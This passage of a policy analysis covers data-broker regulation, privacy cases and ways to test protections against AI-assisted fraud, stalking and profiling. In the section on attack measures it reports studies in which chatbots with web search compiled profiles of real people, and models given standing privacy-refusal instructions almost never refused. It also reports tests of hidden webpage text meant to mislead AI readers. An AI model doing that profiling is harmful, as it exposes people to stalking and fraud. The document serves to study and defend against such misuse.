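The order against General Motors, final since January 2026, bars the company from giving driving data to one type of customer, consumer-reporting agencies, for five years. GM had passed this data to two brokers, which turned it into risk scores for car insurers. Gueorguieva and colleagues note that some drivers then paid more or couldn't get insurance. The order also requires GM to get drivers' express consent to collect most of this data for 20 years.

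Phone companies have stricter duties because the Communications Act requires them to protect customer information. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ordered four carriers to pay about $196 million in total for selling customers' locations to intermediaries, which resold the data. News reports had revealed abuses in 2018. AT&T and Verizon argued that only a jury could impose such a penalty.

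The Supreme Court ruled for the FCC on June 4, 2026, but its reasoning could make the penalties harder to collect. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the Court upheld the FCC's penalty orders because they don't bind anyone. A carrier can refuse to pay, and no interest accrues. The Justice Department then has five years to sue, and must prove the whole case to a jury without any deference to the FCC's findings. More companies may now wait to see whether it sues. AT&T's $57 million share of the penalties equaled about four hours of its 2024 revenue. The decision preserves a federal penalty for selling phone location data, but the penalty applies only to carriers, so an app that sells the same person's coordinates to a broker is outside the FCC's rules.

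### Europe has a broader law and fewer lists

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a company to have a legal basis, such as consent, before it handles anyone's personal data. Brokers need one for every person in their files, including people who have never asked to be removed. On paper this is much stronger than the Delete Act, which leaves brokers free to sell data about the 98 percent of Californians who haven't signed up for deletion.

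Location data about Europeans are still on sale. A broker provided the German sample of 3.6 billion locations for free, and in November 2025 netzpolitik.org, Bayerischer Rundfunk and partner newsrooms reported on similar samples from Belgium. These contained 278 million locations, including some from hundreds of phones inside the European Parliament and the European Commission's headquarters.

Enforcement is slow when a regulator must establish where the data came from and which country's authority is responsible. In 2021 Norway, which applies the EU regulation, fined the dating app Grindr 65 million kroner, then about €6.5 million, for passing users' data to advertising firms without valid consent. The case began with the 2020 test by the security company mnemonic. Grindr was at the start of the chain, where a regulator knows which company to question. Brokers further along may have no office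 in Europe.

Gueorguieva and colleagues describe European enforcement against brokers as case by case, with no systematic oversight, and note that some academics want Europe to copy California's registry. A registry would address the right problem, because European regulators can act against all brokers but have no official list of them. California has such a list, but for most data it must wait for each resident to object.

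### Free speech and public records

Brokers argue that the US Constitution protects their right to publish facts, including addresses. They have some support from *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law restricting the sale and use of doctors' prescribing records for marketing.

The current debate is about laws that protect home addresses. New Jersey passed Daniel's Law in 2020, after a gunman killed Daniel Anderl, the son of federal judge Esther Salas, at the family's home. The law lets judges, prosecutors, police officers and their close relatives tell a business to stop disclosing their home address or unlisted phone number. If the business doesn't comply within 10 business days, they can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. In 2024 Atlas Data Privacy, a company that had taken over the claims of about 19,000 people, sued more than 100 businesses.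 A business that had ignored all of them would owe at least $19 million, which is a more immediate threat than a fine from a small state agency.

Courts have disagreed about such laws. In November 2024 a federal judge in New Jersey rejected the brokers' claim that Daniel's Law is unconstitutional on its face, and the brokers appealed. In August 2025 a federal judge in West Virginia struck down that state's version. An assessor should check the current status of these cases before relying on either law.

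Journalists have a stronger objection to Daniel's Law than brokers do. Charles Kratovil, a New Jersey editor, learned from voting records that his city's police director lived about two hours' drive away, and wanted to publish the address as proof. In June 2025 the state's supreme court ruled that the law could stop him from printing the street address, though he could still name the town. That seems reasonable, because readers needed to know how far away the director lived but not his house number. Cases will be harder to decide when the exact address is newsworthy, for example if an official's home is also the office of a company with public contracts.

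The Delete Act avoids most of this conflict by exempting publicly available information, including property and court records. The exemption makes the law easier to defend, but it leaves out the data that poses the greatest physical danger. A people-search site that copied an address from a property register may be allowed to keep selling it after a DROP request. Vance Boelter used such sites to find Minnesota lawmakers' homes. Daniel's Law covers addresses from public records, but only for the groups it lists. Those groups don't include abuse survivors, who have the most to gain from data protection. New Jersey separately offers survivors a substitute mailing address for use in public records.

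### Sellers and copies the law misses

A broker that never registers doesn't download the deletion list. Registration costs $6,000 a year, rising to $9,500 in January 2027, and registered brokers must process every request. A broker that stays unregistered for a year risks a $73,000 fine if the agency finds it. Some small brokers may take that risk. The registry has nevertheless grown from 522 firms to more than 660 since 2025, perhaps partly because the agency set up a team in November 2025 to pursue brokers. Research cited by Gueorguieva and colleagues found hundreds of brokers registered in one state but missing from other states' registries. Different legal definitions may explain some of those gaps.

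Even reliable deletion can leave copies behind when many firms hold the same record. Suppose 200 brokers have a woman's address and each independently has a 99 percent chance of deleting it properly. The chance that at least one still has it is 87 percent (1 − 0.99^200). A fraudster who buys a list from one broker will almost certainly miss her. A stalker who tries every seller will probably find her, but he has to pay more and search longer, and he may give up. Deletion therefore works better against attackers who don't care whom they find than against someone looking for her in particular.

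The Delete Act also doesn't require a broker to recall copies of a person's data that it has already sold, although the broker must tell its contractors to delete theirs. Acxiom's files listed more than 100 companies as buyers. Californians can ask those companies directly from January 2027, when, according to CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026), ordinary businesses will have to delete data they got from others as well as data they collected themselves. But residents must first find out which companies hold their data and then send each one a separate request, and these requests won't remove copies held by criminals.

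Old copies of the data lose value as people move. By the inventory's estimate, about two in five addresses in a stolen list would be wrong after five years. A deletion law that stops new sales today will therefore protect people better in 2031 than it does now, as long as brokers don't resume collecting data.

### Fraud checks and journalism

Banks and shops use broker data to check whether a new customer is real. If brokers deleted everything, an honest applicant might have to show a document, and a thief using a stolen identity might face fewer automatic checks. California's law largely allows for these checks by exempting data that federal credit-reporting and financial-privacy laws already govern. Since so few people have used DROP, it is too early to know whether deletions cause more fraud or more rejected customers. A bank could find out by comparing the change in failed identity checks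 among Californians after August 2026 with the change in other states.

Restricting sales by purpose, as the withdrawn federal proposal would have done, still lets the bank use the data but makes a scammer's purchase illegal. In the Epsilon case, a large broker sold lists to criminals for a decade, which suggests that someone would also have to check what buyers do with the data.

Reporters use brokers' files to trace witnesses and confirm that they have the right person. Reporters and academics have also exposed much of the trade by posing as ordinary customers. If a law banned all sales of precise location data, nobody could lawfully repeat the German and Belgian investigations by asking a broker for a sample, and regulators would lose one of the few ways to learn that illegal sales continued. Lawmakers could exempt test purchases by journalists and researchers who store the data securely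 and delete it afterward.

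## Choosing a combination of protections and checking that it works

A broker that deletes a woman's address can no longer sell it, but a thief may have a copy and the property register may still show it. Protections are therefore easiest to compare by the route an attacker would use. In the table, a protection "closes" a route if it removes that route for the records it covers, and "narrows" it if it affects only some people, buyers or copies.

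| Protection | Purchase | Breach | Public search | Legal order | Published statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never collecting the data | Closes: nothing to sell | Closes: nothing to steal | Leaves open: others may post it | Closes: nothing to hand over | Closes: nothing to count |
| Deleting data early | Narrows: past buyers keep copies | Narrows: only recent records remain | Leaves open: archives keep old pages | Narrows: only recent records remain | Leaves open: old totals stay public |
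| Differential privacy | Leaves open: raw records still exist | Leaves open: raw records still exist | Leaves open: posts stay exact | Leaves open: raw records still exist | Narrows: hides a person, not a group |
| Deletion requests to brokers | Narrows: only people who ask | Narrows: fewer copies to steal | Narrows: public records are exempt | Leaves open: banks and phone companies keep theirs | Leaves open: no effect on totals |
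| Ban on selling precise location | Closes, if sellers obey | Narrows: fewer firms hold it | Leaves open: posts still show places | Leaves open: collectors keep it | Leaves open: totals stay lawful |
| Warrant rule for government purchases (proposed) | Narrows: binds agencies only | Leaves open: thieves ignore it | Leaves open: anyone can look | Leaves open: judges can approve | Leaves open: no effect on totals |

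Each mark applies to one holder's records, so the information may still be available elsewhere even when the mark is "closes". No protection closes public search, the route AI agents mostly use.

### Measures against the attack itself

Other measures leave the data in place but make them harder to use. An AI company can refuse requests or ban accounts, a website can limit automated lookups, a phone company can verify callers, and a bank can delay payments.

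AI products differ greatly in how often they refuse to profile people. When Chen and colleagues asked for profiles of 30 computer scientists, Google's Deep Research tool refused every time, while most chatbots with web search never refused. A company can therefore make a product refuse, although a blanket refusal also blocks people who are checking their own exposure.

The team also tested a standing instruction that told four models to refuse privacy-invading tasks, using about 1,900 requests across four stages of profiling. Three models refused nothing, and GPT-4o refused about 35 of 510 requests at one stage and none at the others. Even these results overstate how well the defense worked, because the team counted garbled output as a success. Safeguards that judge each request separately can miss harm that appears only in the whole series. Chen and colleagues suggest filters that look for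 repeated profiling, but they didn't test any. All four models are now old, so an assessor should repeat the test on current ones.

Defenses that people could add to their own web pages did no better. The team tested text meant to distract an AI reader or feed it false facts, which worked at most 0.23 percent of the time. The team also recommends, but did not test, steps for organizations that publish information about people, such as using initials in award announcements and removing hidden data from files. Only seven of the 49 images its system collected still contained hidden data, so removing it would leave most pictures as revealing as before. Some volunteers had more success sending erasure requests to the original publishers, with the profile as evidence, and the publishers took down the pages. The team doesn't report how many requests failed.

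Account bans depend on the company noticing the misuse. Anthropic said it banned the accounts behind the 2025 extortion campaign against 17 organizations and built a tool to detect similar activity. Such reports show that companies catch some criminals, but not what share they miss. Research tests can be just as hard to interpret. When Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 scientists from interviews, 22 attempts ended in "refusals or abstentions". The refusals may show that a safeguard worked, but the agent may have abstained only because it found nobody.

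Company controls also don't apply to models whose weights anyone can download. The German phishing team ran its models on its own computers, where no AI company could have refused a request or closed an account. Refusals and bans are therefore more likely to stop a casual attacker than an organized one.

Limits on automated search, like those WhatsApp tightened, slow bulk collection but don't stop a single lookup.

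Caller verification makes it harder to impersonate a bank. US phone companies digitally sign many calls so that the recipient's phone company can check the caller's right to use the displayed number. The signature doesn't prove that the caller is honest, because a fraudster can call from his own number. The British bank Monzo avoids this problem by showing in its app whether its staff are on the phone with the customer.

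Payment delays give the victim and the bank time to notice a fraud. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. In the phishing example, personalization cost 67 cents per extra click. If 2.35 percent of people who click pay $136 each, personalization stops being profitable once the fraudster keeps less than 21 percent of the money. The FBI's team froze 58 percent of the money in the cases it handled. If banks did the same for every payment, the fraudster would keep 42 percent, and personalization would still be profitable. If verification also halved the share of people who pay, the fraudster would only break even on personalization. A generic campaign could remain profitable, because it costs almost nothing to send.

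| Measure | Fraud | Stalking and attack | Targeting by governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI refusals and bans | Narrows: downloadable models remain | Narrows: downloadable models remain | Leaves open: agencies can run their own models |
| Limits on automated search | Narrows: slows bulk collection | Leaves open: one lookup is enough | Leaves open: agencies have their own records |
| Caller and sender verification | Narrows: exposes false identities | Leaves open: attacker needs no call | Leaves open: officers use their real authority |
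| Payment delays | Narrows: allows time to stop a payment | Leaves open, except for ransoms sent through banks | Leaves open: no payment involved |

None of these measures does much against a government, so protection there depends on minimization and on legal limits.

### Four sources for one address

In a hypothetical state of 5 million people, an attacker can look for a home address in four places: broker files, public registers, stolen customer lists and public posts. Each covers 60 percent of residents, and being in one doesn't change a person's chance of being in another. Each source misses 40 percent, so the share of people whose address appears in at least one of n sources is 1 − 0.4^n.

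| Sources left | Share findable | People findable |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 97.4% | 4,872,000 |
| 3 | 93.6% | 4,680,000 |
| 2 | 84% | 4,200,000 |
| 1 | 60% | 3,000,000 |

Removing one source protects only 192,000 people, because nearly everyone in it is also in another. Removing a second protects 480,000 more, and removing a third protects another 1.2 million. A state that closed one source and measured the result might wrongly decide that the policy was useless and stop. AI agents make the overlap more important, because an attacker who once had time to check only one source can now have an agent check all four.

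Voluntary deletion does even less for the population as a whole. If 1.5 percent of residents ask brokers to delete their data, as in California, 75,000 people would make requests, and 45,000 of them are in the broker files. Only 2,880 of those 45,000 appear in none of the other three sources.

Real sources aren't independent, because brokers copy public registers and thieves steal from brokers. If all four covered exactly the same people, 60 percent of residents would be findable, and removing three sources wouldn't change that. An assessor can measure the overlap by searching for consenting volunteers in every source and counting those who appear in only one, since removing that source would protect them. If the sources were independent, each would be the only one listing 3.84 percent of residents, which matches the fall from 97.4 to 93.6 percent when one source is removed.

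A state can't realistically close all four sources for everyone, but it could try for a small group. At the invented town's rate, the state would have 15,000 abuse survivors who have moved to escape someone. Suppose officials help each of them get a substitute mailing address, remove old entries and check relatives' posts. If 5 percent of the entries in each source remain, each source then covers 3 percent of the group, and the share who can be found falls from 97.4 to 11.5 percent (1 − 0.97^4). About 1,700 people would still be exposed, so the survivors in most danger would need other protection as well.

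### Live location has fewer substitutes

A stalker who loses one source of addresses can turn to another, but few sources show where a phone is today. Suppose brokers have location data less than a day old on 40 percent of the state's 5 million residents, and hidden trackers or shared family accounts independently expose 5 percent. An effective ban on selling location data would reduce the number of people exposed from 2.15 million (43 percent) to 250,000 (5 percent).

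Old copies also lose their value within days, while old addresses stay useful for years. The ban wouldn't stop a government from ordering a phone company to provide live locations.

For location data, a ban is likely to work better than deletion on request. CalPrivacy (2026) reported that by July 15 only a third of requests on California's deletion platform included an identifier for a phone, car or television, so at least two-thirds gave brokers no advertising ID to match.

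For this state, a reasonable combination would start with a ban on selling precise location data and address protection for people in hiding. Verification and payment delays would do more against fraud than removing one source of addresses. A warrant rule would cover government purchases of data, which the other measures barely affect.

### Test purchases and planted records

The most direct way to check a sales ban is to try to buy the data, as the Duke team did with military records, before and after the ban takes effect. The buyer should approach the same brokers with the same story and request the same fields each time. To avoid creating a new file on strangers, the buyer can ask only for quotes and record counts, or buy volunteers' records. Repeating the test for people in a neighboring state without the ban provides a comparison. If the number of brokers willing to sell falls from eight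 to four in the regulated state and from eight to seven next door, the ban probably accounts for three of the four that stopped, though a determined buyer may need only one seller.

Planted records can show which companies pass data on. A tester signs up for apps, loyalty cards and warranties under an invented name, using a different email address for each. If a stranger writes to an address that only one company received, that company sold, shared or lost it. Van Kempen and colleagues found that three brokers used details the team had supplied in privacy requests to send marketing to the invented people, which California law forbids. Because the team used one email address for all its deletion requests and another for all its opt-outs, the address alone couldn't have shown which broker was responsible if an outside company had written. Receiving no messages is only weak evidence that a company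 kept the data to itself, because a buyer may use a record to set prices or choose targets without contacting the person.

To check whether brokers comply with deletion requests, van Kempen and colleagues suggest having real people ask for their data to be deleted and later request a copy of whatever remains. But over 40 percent of brokers ignored access requests in the team's earlier study, and a broker that hid leftover data from the second request would pass the test. In *Californians can protect their personal data with one click* (2026), journalists at The Markup also asked readers to help find out whether brokers honor requests made through the new platform.

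### Identification tests and surveys

A re-identification test with consenting people measures whether the remaining data can still identify them. AI models improve between a test run before a protection takes effect and one run after it, which makes the results harder to compare. Suppose an agent identifies 50 percent of volunteers before the protection. Afterward, the same agent identifies 35 percent and a newer one identifies 55 percent. The protection cut the original agent's success by 15 percentage points, but people are more exposed than before. Running only the newer agent would make the protection look useless, and running only the old one would hide the increased exposure. To run both, the tester has to keep the old model available, which is easier with downloadable weights.

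Surveys of victims come closest to measuring harm. A random sample of residents, including people who never complained to the police, can report whether they lost money, received threats or had a stranger turn up at home, and what the attacker already knew about them. But a survey needs about 6,700 people before the protections change and another 6,700 afterward to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in yearly fraud victims from 5 to 4 percent of adults. Stalking by a stranger who bought an address is too rare for such a survey to measure, so shelters and police would have to examine individual cases.

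### What removal services achieve

Consumer Reports' *Data Defense* gives some idea of how well deletion from brokers' files works in practice. In 2023 it tested seven companies that charge to remove people from these files, using 28 volunteers, and checked 13 people-search sites itself. It found 332 profiles, about 12 per person. After four months, 117 (35 percent) were gone, leaving about eight per person. For another four volunteers, staff filled in the sites' opt-out forms by hand and removed 33 of 47 profiles (70 percent), leaving three or four per person.

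Price was a poor guide to quality. A service charging $19.99 a year removed 65 percent of profiles, one charging $249 removed 68 percent, and one charging $120 removed 4 percent. Only four people tried each service, so small differences mean little. Californians, who had a legal right to opt out, did no better than New Yorkers, who had no state privacy law, but this was before California's single deletion platform existed.

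*Measuring the Accuracy and Effectiveness of PII Removal Services* (He, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) studied four services with 71 participants, mostly students. After 30 days, the services reported removing an average of 48.2 percent of each person's records. That figure relies on the services' own reports, and one service didn't distinguish records it had removed from records it had never found. When 25 participants reviewed the records, they recognized only 41.1 percent as their own. If a customer's dashboard shows 100 removals, only about 41 may be her own records, and the rest may describe people with similar names.

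The same study found that 71.7 percent of the brokers that ten removal services covered appeared in none of the four state registries. Some of these may fall outside the states' definitions of a broker, but a deletion platform that sends requests only to registered brokers would miss all of them.

### Signs of failure

**Attackers switch to stolen data.** One sign is that test purchases of data fail while victims still report callers who know their account numbers or old addresses. Another is that a planted email address starts receiving scams after the only company that had it suffers a breach. The remedy is then data minimization rather than tighter sales rules.

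**Deleted records can return.** Brokers keep buying new data, and The Record reported that deleted profiles often reappeared weeks or months later. The Consumer Reports test didn't measure how often this happens, because staff stopped checking a profile once it disappeared. An assessor should search again after one, three, six and twelve months. These searches should include AI search tools, because Chen and colleagues describe cases in which such tools still showed people's phone numbers after the original posts were gone.

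**Official figures count requests.** Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* reports that 145 brokers told the state they had received no deletion requests, while the location company Cuebiq reported processing 26 million in 2024. Cuebiq's total included people's advertising opt-out choices, so it doesn't show that Cuebiq is the most protective broker. The zeros are also doubtful. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that the 2025 registry turned blank answers into zeros, so a zero could mean either no requests or no answer.

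Counts of deletions are better, but Tobin points out that a broker that held one detail about a person counts the same as one that held a full profile. An assessor can avoid both problems by reporting the share of volunteers whose current address a stranger can still find, along with the date and sources of the search.
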